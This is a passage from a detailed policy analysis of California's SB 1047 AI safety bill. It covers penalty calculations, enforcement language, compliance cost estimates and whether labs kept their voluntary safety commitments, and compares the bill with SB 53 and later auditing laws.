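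The final text set no overall cap on penalties for developers and did not explain how to count violations. Suppose a lab with a $1 billion model neglected its security, ignored its safety plan and released the model without safeguards, and each failure contributed to the same accident. The maximum penalty would have been $100 million if a court treated these as one violation, or $700 million if it treated them as a first violation and two later ones.

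The lowest figures are also uncertain. Fine-tuning that cost a little over $10 million could create a new covered model. If "used to train the covered model" refers only to the fine-tuning, the maximum first penalty was about $1 million. If it also includes the original training, which another company had paid for, the maximum was at least ten times as high.

The fines for auditors and cluster operators were much smaller. A cloud company that earned $100 million from a training run and never checked who the customer was would have risked $50,000 for a first violation, or 0.05% of its earnings from the run. Reaching the $10 million limit would have taken about a hundred related violations. Auditors would have faced the same amounts, mainly for intentional or reckless violations of the audit rules.

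The clause on auditors contains a drafting error. It specifically lists an auditor's violations of "paragraph (6)", but that paragraph requires the developer to publish the audit report. The drafters presumably meant paragraph (7), which forbids auditors to knowingly make material misrepresentations. The error would have changed little, because the clause also covered intentional violations, which include knowing misrepresentations.

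### "For a violation of this chapter"

Readers who knew the bill well disagreed about what its enforcement section meant. In *I think you are misunderstanding the bill*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader told another that the key phrase was "for a violation of this chapter" and quoted the bill's definition of critical harm.

The argument appears to be that harm alone would not have made a developer liable. The state would first have had to prove that the developer had broken one of the bill's rules, and the main safety rules were about preventing critical harm. If a careful lab's chatbot gave bad advice about a barbecue and a user burned down a shed, the lab would face no penalty for the property damage because it had not broken a rule. The argument is correct, but readers who start with the list of harms can easily miss it.

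That does not necessarily mean only critical harm counted. Developers had a duty to guard against critical harm, but neglecting that duty could cause much smaller harm, as with Marlstone's transformer. The penalty clause has its own list of harms, and the Legislature could have written "critical harm" there if it had meant to restrict penalties to such cases. The violation did have to *cause* the harm, which would have ruled out many small cases. If a lab had skipped its yearly audit and a fraudster had then used its model to empty someone's bank account, the state would have struggled to show that an audit would have prevented the theft.

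The same phrase suggests a broader power to seek court orders. The Attorney General could sue "for a violation", and the clause on injunctions adds no further condition, so a violation that had harmed nobody was enough to bring a case.

The section was not easy to read, which partly excuses people who summarised it badly. Wiener has little excuse, because the committee had included the words "imminent risk or threat to public safety" in its plain-English summary of his bill two weeks before he wrote his letter.

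### Anthropic's request and the August amendments

In a commentary friendly to the bill, Brookings called the change to enforcement the most significant amendment and reported that Anthropic, the AI lab that makes Claude, had asked for it. Brookings wrote that before the change, the Attorney General could have sued over "negligent pre-harm safety practices", which contradicts Wiener's July letter. Anthropic's request also counts against the letter, because the company would have had no reason to ask for less enforcement before harm if the bill had allowed none.

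A developer has a clear reason to want the change. If the state can seek penalties before any harm occurs, a company can end up in court over whether its safety plan is good enough, while experts still disagree about how to test these models. For a lab with a $1 billion model, losing one such case could cost $100 million. If the state can seek penalties only after harm occurs or when it is imminent, the company can choose its own precautions and pays if they fail.

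The opposing argument is that a penalty after a disaster comes too late for the victims. Like lawsuits, it may also deter too little because a bankrupt company cannot pay. Brookings thought the amendment "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill.

The change was a real concession to the labs, but it left the state with a way to act early. In June, by the committee's account, the harm condition applied to court orders and damages, and none was stated for civil penalties. The final text has a harm condition for the main penalty but none for court orders. A lab with a poor safety plan and no accidents would have risked a large fine under the June rules, whereas under the final text it risked a court order to improve the plan, and punishment for contempt if it ignored the order. The final text also no longer names shutdown or deletion among the orders a court could make, though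 its wording is probably broad enough to include them.

Brookings was therefore wrong to write that the Attorney General could now sue companies only "once critical harm is imminent or has already occurred". The bill put no such limit on lawsuits. It did limit the main penalty to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent, but the harm required was much less than critical harm.

The mistake is awkward because the article urged Newsom to judge the bill on its actual text. But it does not seem to have been an attempt to promote the bill by making it sound harmless, since Brookings presented the supposed limit as a weakness that left people less protected.

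### Whether the liability was smaller than existing law

Wiener made the broader claim that liability under the bill was "profoundly smaller and more narrow" than under existing law. That claim combines comparisons of who could sue, over what conduct, and for how much.

He was right about who could sue. Under tort law, anyone injured by a model can sue, and a large accident may lead to thousands of cases. Under SB 1047, only the Attorney General could sue a developer over its safety duties. The final text made a small exception for employees, who could ask a court for a temporary order if an employer retaliated against them. One public plaintiff can still be more formidable than many private ones. The state does not have to show that it was injured, and it would have had audit reports, signed statements and whistleblowers' complaints that an ordinary victim would have had to fight to obtain.

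Negligence law covers every kind of carelessness by every developer, and SB 1047 left out nearly all of that. But the bill also covered violations that had hurt nobody, such as the missing audit at Larkspur, the other invented lab. "More narrow" is therefore accurate about the number of companies and the kinds of danger, but wrong about how early the law could apply, which was the part Wiener chose to spell out.

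Whether the maximum penalty is larger than the compensation for negligence depends on the size of the accident. In the original version of the Marlstone case, the electricity company loses $600 million of equipment. If Marlstone's model cost $200 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $20 million, which is small beside what the victims could recover in negligence if they won. In the version with a single burnt-out transformer, the owner would recover $40,000, while the maximum penalty is still $20 million. The maximum first penalty exceeds the compensation whenever the damage is less than a tenth of what the model cost to train. The bill allowed the maximum even for a transformer, though a court would probably have imposed far less.

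The bill left victims' existing rights in place, so the penalty would also have come on top of any compensation, and a covered developer's total liability could only have increased. Wiener fairly compared the liability the bill added with the liability that already existed, but a developer's lawyers would have cared about the sum of the two.

His claim is most accurate for the startup founders he most wanted to reassure. A startup that never trained or heavily fine-tuned a model above the bill's thresholds had no duties under the developer rules, however badly its product behaved, and the bill did not change its position under tort law. He had written several times in the letter before the sentence about a catastrophe that the bill did not cover startups, which would have been enough to answer the founders' worry.

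## The claim that compliance would be light and cheap

Supporters mostly used adjectives to describe the burden SB 1047 would place on companies. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the requirements were "not onerous". *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) quotes Wiener calling the bill "a light touch, basic safety bill" that July. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, dated 11 August, Wiener called the requirements "modest and straightforward". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *In Support of SB 1047*, a blog post published while the bill was on Newsom's desk, that the bill "does remarkably little" given the ferocity of the debate.

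None of the four put a dollar figure on compliance, and none used a phrase as strong as "trivially cheap".

"Light" can mean that a company needs no licence, that it can choose how to comply, that compliance costs little, or that compliance costs little compared with a training run costing more than $100 million. A rule can be light in one of these senses but not in another, just as a fishing licence is inexpensive but mandatory.

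### Why supporters called it light

The committee called compliance "not onerous" because the bill had a high cost threshold, its risk assessments overlapped with existing practice, and its shutdown duty was limited. These are fair points, but none concerns the outside audit, which the committee's amendments had just made compulsory.

"Straightforward" is the harder word to defend in Wiener's phrase. He told Lofgren in the same letter that lawmakers who waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything. That is a good argument for legislating early, but in making it he also admitted that companies would have had to work out for themselves what the law required.

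Aaronson listed what he took to be the bill's main contents: a safety plan and notice to the government, protection for whistleblowers, and lawsuits if a careless company's model caused a catastrophe. He qualified the list with "unless I'm badly mistaken", but he was mistaken to omit the yearly audit, the signed statement and the 72-hour incident reports, which would have made up most of the recurring paperwork.

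### No licence needed

Wiener told Lofgren that the bill did not require "licensing or pre-clearance from a government entity", which he said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended. His description of the bill was accurate in August and remained so for the final text, although the auditor's certificate in the late June draft had come close to a licence.

The lack of a licensing requirement also affects cost, because a company that needs permission earns nothing from an expensive model while it waits.

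### Freedom in how to comply

Wiener also contrasted the bill with "a rigid set of requirements". He was right about safety methods, which the bill left largely to the developer, but wrong about paperwork. The bill specified who had to sign documents, when they were due and how long developers had to keep them.

This freedom can also cost money. If a law lists the tests it requires, an engineer can run them and stop, but if it requires reasonable care, the company has to decide how much is enough and will probably pay lawyers to check. *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, an article in Hyperdimensional, a newsletter critical of the bill, made a similar complaint about the spring version. It described the best practices that the bill relied on as "live fields of science", still in dispute among leading practitioners.

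Fixed rules written in 2024, the alternative to the bill's flexible approach, would soon have required labs to run outdated tests. Flexibility made the bill less intrusive and more durable, but it did not clearly make compliance cheaper.

### The opponents' case on cost

Opponents were no better at supplying numbers. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, which urged legislators to vote no on the amended bill, warned of "high compliance costs" without estimating them. It also warned that identity checks would drive customers away from American cloud providers, a cost to those providers rather than to AI labs. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes the group's lawyer, Jess Miers, on the "substantial upfront investment" that developers would need before they knew whether their products were viable.

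The most ambitious document was Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), which the California Chamber of Commerce published on its website. It predicted that "substantial portions" of California's AI industries would close or leave the state, but said that the loss was difficult to quantify. It gave no estimate of what a covered developer would pay to comply, and most of its figures described the size of the industry instead. It also made an arithmetic error, reporting a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32% instead of 132%.

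The bill counted only computing towards its $100 million threshold, but Encina argued that startups could not know whether the threshold covered them because it was unclear whether data and salaries counted. Encina also warned that growing computing power would bring in many more models. Because a model had to pass the dollar threshold too, that would have happened only if companies also spent more. Falling computing prices would have worked in startups' favour.

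Andreessen Horowitz made the best version of the argument in its letter of 2 August. It wrote that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" for this work, while startups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. It predicted that lawyers would tell executives to list every conceivable risk in the yearly certification, making it longer and less informative. It also expected auditors and companies to struggle because there were no agreed standard measures of AI safety. The firm conceded that these duties might look simple to a large, established company.

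Given that concession, both sides could accept that Google would hardly notice the cost. They still disagreed about the burden on a young company that had raised enough money to train a covered model but had little left over.

### What a developer would have paid for

Testing needs people who understand biology and hacking as well as AI, and computing time to run the model. The duty to consider what other people might do to the model later is the hardest part to price. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Nick Moran argued that no developer could test for this even in principle. The original developer stayed responsible for versions that others had spent up to $10 million fine-tuning, and for versions they had combined with any amount of other software. A single fine-tuning trial at the top of that range would cost nearly $10 million in computing alone, but reasonable care would probably not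 have required one. Aaronson replied that anyone with access to a model's weights can easily remove its safety training by fine-tuning. If so, a much cheaper trial would reveal most of the danger.

Security costs have no natural upper limit. The bill required developers to consider well-funded attackers, including those working for states, and a lab can always add protection against them by hiring another guard or isolating another server.

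The audit would have required a fee and staff time to answer the auditor's questions and find documents. The officer's verification would have cost less, since most of it would have been reading what the testers, engineers and auditor had produced. Record-keeping would have included the incident reports and the whistleblower channel. Legal review would have been heaviest in the first year, when the lab was writing its protocol and nobody knew how a court would interpret the law.

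Finally, complying might have delayed a model's release, which could have cost the lab more than any of its direct compliance expenses.

Other audit rules give some idea of the likely cost. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies to assess their financial controls every year, and requires many of them to pay an outside auditor to check. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission predicted an average cost of about $91,000 per company, excluding the auditor's fee. In 2005 Financial Executives International, a professional association, surveyed 217 companies and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. The two figures cover different companies and expenses, so the prediction was off by less than the full difference, but it gave large companies little idea of what they would spend.

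At the low end, California's privacy regulator estimated in 2024 that its proposed rules, which included cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments, would cost some 52,000 businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year, or roughly $67,000 each. Most of those businesses have nothing a foreign intelligence service would want to steal, so an AI lab's audit would surely have cost closer to the Sarbanes-Oxley figure.

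### A rough estimate for two models

Consider two labs in their first year under the final text. One trains a model for just over $100 million and the other trains one for $1 billion. Every input below is an assumption, chosen to be plausible and easy to change:

- An employee costs $500,000 a year. Encina gives an average wage of $215,968 for the California research industry that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, and skilled AI staff cost more than the average.
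- Testing takes 8 people at the smaller lab and 30 at the larger, plus computing worth 1% of the training run.
- Security takes 10 people and $3 million of equipment and services, or 60 people and $20 million.
- The auditor charges $1 million or $3 million, and 2 or 6 employees deal with the audit.
- The officer's verification takes 1 or 2 people. Records, incident reports and the whistleblower channel take 2 or 4.
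- Lawyers work 1,000 or 2,000 hours at $1,500 an hour, including their help with the protocol.

A lab with valuable software would test and protect it even without the bill, so only part of the cost of these activities is due to the bill. The columns headed "extra" show that part, assuming each lab already does 80% of the testing, 90% of the security work, and none of the other activities.

| Item, in millions of dollars | $100 million model, full | Extra | $1 billion model, full | Extra |
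|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 5.0 | 1.0 | 25 | 5 |
| Security | 8.0 | 0.8 | 50 | 5 |
| Yearly audit | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6 | 6 |
| Officer's verification | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Records and reports | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 2 |
| Legal review | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **18.0** | **6.8** | **87** | **22** |
| Share of training cost | 18% | 6.8% | 8.7% | 2.2% |

Security is the largest part of the full cost, at 44% for the smaller lab and 57% for the larger. The audit is the largest extra cost for both, because it is the only substantial item they were not already buying. Aaronson left the audit duty out of his list, and the committee left it out of its reasons, but it may well have been the most expensive addition.

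In dollars, compliance would not have been cheap by the standards of most businesses. Relative to the cost of the training run, it would have been modest for the $1 billion model and noticeable for the $100 million one. The smaller lab would have paid about three times as large a share because many of the costs, such as writing a safety plan, do not grow in proportion to the cost of the model.

The smaller lab could also be the startup that Andreessen Horowitz had in mind. If it had raised $150 million and spent $100 million on the final training run, the extra $6.8 million would take about 14% of what remained for salaries, offices and everything else. This example is consistent with the committee's statement that the bill "does not create exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models", but the expense would certainly have mattered to the founders.

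### How the answer changes

The most doubtful assumption is that labs already had 90% of the necessary security. If a court expected serious protection against state-backed hackers and the labs had only half of it, the extra cost would rise to $10 million for the smaller model and $42 million for the larger. No other single line in the table is as likely to change the total by so much.

Developers would also have had to keep up the audit, the statement, the records and the security each year while the model stayed in use. Two more years would bring the extra cost to about $15 million for the smaller model and $50 million for the larger, or 15% and 5% of the training cost. But a lab with several covered models could have spread some of this cost over all of them, since one audit could cover the whole company. The extra cost would also be a smaller share of a lab's whole budget, since the final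 training run is only part of the cost of developing a model.

A delayed release could cost more than all the other extra items combined. Suppose each model has to earn back its training cost in a year, so a week of sales is worth about $1.9 million for the smaller model and $19 million for the larger. If the lab never recovers the sales it loses, a delay of three and a half weeks for the smaller model, or eight days for the larger, would cost as much as those other items.

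Under the final text, labs had little reason to expect routine delays of that length, because they did not have to wait for an official or an auditor and most already tested models before release. A lab might have had to hold a model back for months if a test revealed a serious danger, but that was the purpose of the law. Under the June wording, a lab might have finished a model but still lacked a certificate. Dropping that certificate probably saved companies more than any cut in paperwork could have.

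### What labs were already spending

Supporters relied heavily on the difference between the full cost of compliance and the extra cost the bill would add, although they did not put it in those terms. The campaign's *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* answered a question about feasibility by pointing out that many leading developers already did similar testing and disclosure. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that most companies were already testing because of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Goldman reports that he added that the bill was "just making it so that it's law".

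This argument is sound for testing, and it is the main reason the extra cost in the table is so far below the full cost. But it does not apply to the audit, and it holds only for companies that were actually testing. A lab with a covered model, weak security and no testers would have faced roughly the full $18 million or $87 million. The bill would therefore have cost careless labs the most. That is a reasonable way to distribute the cost of a safety law, but "light touch" would have been a poor description of what those labs faced.

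The committee's June amendments probably also raised costs for companies trailing the leaders. The amendments removed the limited duty exemption, which these companies could have claimed before training a model no more capable than existing ones. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a sympathetic post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this probably made compliance "notably more expensive" without improving safety. Without the exemption, the companies had to go through the whole process. They could still have argued that a weak model needed few safeguards, so the testing and precautions might have been simple, but they would have needed the audit and the statement regardless.

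Anthropic's opinion is useful evidence because the company would have had to pay for compliance. In June 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast interview that the regulation envisioned in the bill came too early, and that the industry should first agree on what a responsible scaling policy involves. After the August amendments, the company wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", as quoted by Aaronson. This suggests that Anthropic considered compliance workable, but not necessarily cheap, since a bill's benefits can outweigh its costs even when those costs are high. Anthropic also already had its own safety framework, so its extra costs would have been among the lowest in the industry.

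### What the state expected to spend

The California Legislature's appropriations committees estimate what a bill would cost the state, so their estimates can mislead readers who want to know what it would cost companies. According to *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, the Senate's committee listed "increased incarceration costs" among the leading costs of the spring version of the bill. Those costs, presumably for imprisoning people convicted under the perjury clause, would not fall on AI labs.

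The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) made similar estimates for SB 53, Wiener's follow-up bill. It reported that the Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants, who would handle incident reports, investigations and enforcement. Planning for CalCompute would cost another $2.5 million. These figures suggest that a state can supervise a handful of labs with a small office, but they don't cover what the labs would spend.

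The June version of SB 1047 would have passed some state costs on to companies by requiring the Frontier Model Division to charge fees, including one for each certification, high enough to cover its reasonable expenses. If the Division had cost $2 million a year and ten developers had split that equally, each would have paid $200,000 a year, a small addition to the totals above.

SB 1047 would have been light compared with paying for a larger regulator. The *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026) examined a proposed California ballot measure to create a commission that would oversee certain frontier AI companies. It estimated that the measure would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees, assessments and penalties on companies would generally cover. If ten companies split $30 million a year equally, each would pay $3 million, which is more than the smaller lab's audit.

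### Whether enough auditors existed

A company can budget for an audit only if somebody is qualified to carry it out. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in a committee analysis of a later auditing bill (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). They wrote that the system lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for such complex work.

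These groups opposed an auditing bill, so they had a reason to exaggerate. But Anthropic, which favoured outside testing, had written in March 2024 that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". It wanted industry, government and researchers to build trial versions of such testing first. If that was true of testing in 2024, an auditor required to start work in 2026 would have had little established practice to follow.

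The shortage was worse for some parts of the audit than for others. Accounting and cybersecurity firms already check whether a company follows its written procedures, limits access to its systems and keeps proper records, so they could have done much of the SB 1047 audit with some training. Far fewer people could have judged whether a lab had adequately tested if its models could help someone make biological weapons, and many of those people worked for the labs or were paid by them. The first auditors would probably have checked the paperwork thoroughly but hesitated to challenge the labs about dangerous capabilities.

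The main difficulty would have been the lack of a settled professional standard for auditing, not the cost. Even if a shortage of auditors had tripled the auditor's fee, the estimated extra cost would have risen from $6.8 million to $8.8 million for the smaller model and from $22 million to $28 million for the larger, which a lab could have afforded.

California was slow to close this gap. SB 53 originally contained an audit rule too, which by July 2025 was due to start in 2030, but the Legislature removed it before passing the bill. In September 2026, eight months after SB 1047's first audit year would have begun, Newsom signed two laws about auditors. SB 813 sets up a system for recognising "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that can assess AI models, and gives the state until the start of 2028 to write the criteria. A California Senate press release from the law's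 author, Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It requires large frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit report resembles the one in SB 1047, but must also describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would both have to pay for audits, publicly supported the bill, so they evidently thought a yearly audit was tolerable by 2026.

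In their defence, supporters of SB 1047 could fairly note that the Illinois legislature gave companies about seventeen months between signature and the first audit year, while SB 1047 would have given them about fifteen. Supporters could also argue that few people train as AI auditors until a law creates demand for their work, so a mandate in 2024 would have started the profession two years earlier.

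However, one difference between the Illinois law and SB 1047 supports Andreessen Horowitz's argument. Illinois requires audits only of developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. SB 1047 had no revenue test, so a startup with no sales and a model that cost $100 million to train would have needed an auditor in 2026, when even the largest labs would have had trouble finding a good one.

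## Whether a bill can add little and still be needed

Wiener wrote in his August 2024 letter to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that the bill would make the largest labs perform safety evaluations they had "repeatedly committed to perform", and that the public should not have to rely on "voluntary, unenforceable industry commitments". Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) had made the same two claims on 7 August in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They wrote that large developers had already promised "many of the safety measures outlined in SB 1047", but that the state could not simply rely on those promises because companies had "massive incentives to do otherwise".

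A sceptic could reasonably ask why the state needed a law if the labs had already agreed to what it required. Supporters' descriptions of the bill contrasted most sharply on 28 August, when Wiener said it codified existing commitments and Teri Olle, who led one of its sponsors, called the Assembly vote "a watershed moment". In Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), she said that Big Tech had "run roughshod over safety" for decades and that "today that changes".

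### The missing premise

The apparent contradiction needs three premises:

1. The largest labs have already promised to do what the bill requires.
2. A bill that requires only what companies have promised changes nothing.
3. The public cannot rely on the promises, so the bill would change something.

The first two together imply that the bill changes nothing, which contradicts the third. But none of the supporters quoted here asserted the second, and it is false. Whether a law changes anything depends on what companies would do without it, and their promises are only partial evidence of that.

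SB 1047 would have required labs to test models for catastrophic abilities, which they had already promised to do. Suppose Larkspur, the invented lab from earlier sections, tests every model, while its rival Marlstone drops half its tests to release a model sooner. With only voluntary commitments, Marlstone risks bad publicity if someone finds out. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order the tests. Larkspur would have tested its models anyway, but it could not have decided to stop the following year, and it would have had less reason to fear losing business to a careless rival.

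So enforceability is a real addition, and supporters could say without contradiction that the labs had promised to test and that the state should make them do it. Calling the promises "unenforceable" was a slight exaggeration, since regulators can sometimes treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. But deception is hard to prove when the promise is as loosely worded as most of these were.

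This defence contradicts the supporters' claims that the bill "only" restated the promises or added "nothing new". If the bill was needed because it made the promises enforceable, then enforceability was new and important. The defence also covers only the duties that companies had promised to carry out, not the audit, the shutdown duty or the customer checks, which would have been new even if every lab had kept its promises.

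Supporters' claim that compliance would be light held only for labs that were already keeping their safety promises, but the bill would have improved safety most at labs that were not. Supporters could not consistently tell the public that a lab was untrustworthy and tell that lab it had almost nothing left to do. They could, however, say that most leading labs were behaving well in 2024 and that nothing obliged them to continue.

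Some press coverage was more precise than Wiener's own statement. CalMatters (2024) reported that his purpose was to codify "safety testing that companies already agreed to", which limits the claim to safety testing, the part of the bill where the claim was strongest.

### Whether companies kept their White House promises

The third premise is partly a factual claim about the companies. The most detailed evidence comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording, and scored all 16 signers using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest by discussion with their coauthors.

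On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best, with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The overall scores are a poor guide to the promises relevant to SB 1047, because they also cover subjects such as watermarks and education. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that generate either. Companies did worse on the indicators closest to the bill's duties.

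| What the company had promised | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report the model's capabilities | 16 |
| Take at least one of three steps to secure model weights | 5 |
| Red-team for all the listed kinds of risk | 2 |
| Share information on risks with governments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the red-teaming indicator. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft did not, although all four were large enough to train a covered model. Wang and colleagues give the average score for weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because eleven companies scored zero and the other five met at most two of the three indicators, so the average could not have exceeded 21%.

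A company could keep its promise and still score zero, because Wang and colleagues gave credit only for actions that the company had published evidence of. They acknowledge that most of the commitments did not require publication. Labs also have good reasons not to publish details of their defences against thieves. The study is therefore much better evidence that outsiders could not check the promises than that companies ignored them.

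That still supports a modest version of the third premise, because people cannot safely rely on a promise if they cannot find out whether the company is keeping it. The study's recommendation that future commitments "enable public verification" also supports something like SB 1047's outside audit, which the companies had not promised. But the results came out a year after the debate, so in 2024 supporters were relying on general experience with industry promises.

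### Whether they kept their Seoul promises

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each signer had to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit in France. That month The Midas Project (2025), a group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises, announced that most of the original sixteen signers, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully met the commitment. Full compliance is a demanding test, since a company could fail it by publishing an incomplete framework.

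METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a simpler count of which companies have published a framework. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that four more companies had joined the original sixteen. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that by late 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, six had not, and IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. Ten of the original sixteen had published one, and Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing.

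The ten included all the best-known American labs. The companies that SB 1047 was most likely to cover had therefore kept the plainest Seoul promise, at least eventually. A critic of the bill could fairly cite this as evidence in favour of voluntary commitments.

The contents of the frameworks are less reassuring. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

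These scores measure how far the documents fall short of a deliberately high standard, which the companies had never promised to meet. They do not measure the companies' conduct. The study discloses that the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study's findings about particular promises are more useful for judging SB 1047. Many of the frameworks say that a company "may" take an important step, such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", so no outsider can show that the company has broken its promise.

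Some promises also became weaker. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds and a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, which the company released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. In August xAI published its final framework without those thresholds or the commitment to outside testing. The clearest broken promise in any of these studies is that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its evaluations, although it had promised to share such results.

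Anthropic changed its policy more openly. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally, and the company published a long explanation. The policy had reached version 3.4 later that year, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Revising a policy doesn't necessarily break a promise, and the Seoul text allowed companies' approaches to evolve. But a company can change a promise it wrote itself when keeping it becomes burdensome.

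SB 1047 would have let developers revise their safety plans too, as long as they published material changes within 30 days. But supporters had a good case on this point, because the revised plans would still have had to meet the duty of reasonable care, which developers could not have rewritten.

### SB 53 as a comparison

In September 2025, a year later, Wiener's office used "codifies" again, this time for his new bill, SB 53. It wrote in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made commitments to test their models and adopt safety protocols, and that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". Newsom signed the bill that month. SB 1047 and SB 53 differed a great deal in what they required, so the same description probably doesn't fit both.

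| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, September 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must meet the duty of reasonable care | Must explain the company's own approach |
| Test results | Kept on record | Summary published with the model |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
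| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees, and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Customer checks by computing providers | Required | None |
| Maximum penalty for a safety violation | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million |

"Codifies" describes SB 53 more accurately than SB 1047. SB 53's main requirement is that large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, which is close to what companies had promised in Seoul. The bill also requires them to publish summaries of their risk assessments, as they had promised the White House, whereas SB 1047 would have let them keep the results private. The 2025 press release is also clearer about what is being codified. "These voluntary commitments" refers to the testing and safety protocols named in the sentences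 before it. Elsewhere, the release describes some of the bill's requirements as "world-first".

The release also said that SB 53 imposed no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. That was not true of SB 1047, which would have imposed large penalties on a developer that broke its rules and caused harm.

The two bills differ in which incidents companies must report, as well as in their deadlines. SB 53 requires companies to report the theft of model weights only if it results in death or injury. In the earlier example, SB 1047 would have given Larkspur three days to tell the state that thieves had copied its weights, even if nobody was hurt.

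The audit requirement was the main provision lost in negotiation. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis proposed yearly outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The audits were dropped by September, and the committee's next analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists their removal first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The list also includes a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the loss of whistleblower protection for contractors.

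There is good evidence that SB 1047's audit requirement, which SB 53 left out, went beyond existing practice, though the same may not be true of everything SB 53 omitted. Most labs had not agreed to an auditor with access to everything and a duty to publish its findings. Even in 2025, only two of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied, G42 and Anthropic, had committed to roughly yearly outside reviews of whether they followed their frameworks, and Anthropic limited its reviews to procedure. OpenAI promised outside checks of its security and safeguards, but not of its compliance as a whole.

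The inference is much weaker for the shutdown duty, because labs could usually turn off their own copies of a model, even though none had promised to keep that ability. The July analysis notes that SB 53, "unlike SB 1047", did not require the ability to shut a model down, but it gives no sign that companies had forced the removal of that requirement from the new bill.

The companies had made no definite promise to report incidents or protect whistleblowers, yet both requirements survived in SB 53 in narrower forms. Lawmakers and much of the industry can therefore accept a new duty. Companies may also oppose a legal duty to do what they already do, because they could then be penalized for lapses. Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 shows which requirements were politically difficult in 2025, but not what labs were doing in August 2024. Illinois later decided to require audits, which suggests that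 the politics changed quickly.

### Supporters who described the additions plainly

Some supporters did not need the "codifies" argument because they said openly what the bill would add. In his guide to the August text, thezvi wrote that the "main thing" the bill added to current law was transparency. He expected that companies would publish their safety plans and undergo yearly audits, and that outsiders would notice bad plans and warn the companies. If the warnings failed, he thought public pressure would follow, and in a serious enough case the state could go to court. He still called the bill "light-touch", which shows that a supporter could use that phrase while acknowledging that the bill would change things.

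The word "transparency" leaves out the shutdown duty and the ban on unsafe releases, but thezvi called it only the "main thing", and his longer reading of the bill covers both. After the veto, he summarized the required safeguards as mostly having a policy, disclosing it and following it. This summary is less complete but still describes a legal duty that labs did not have before.

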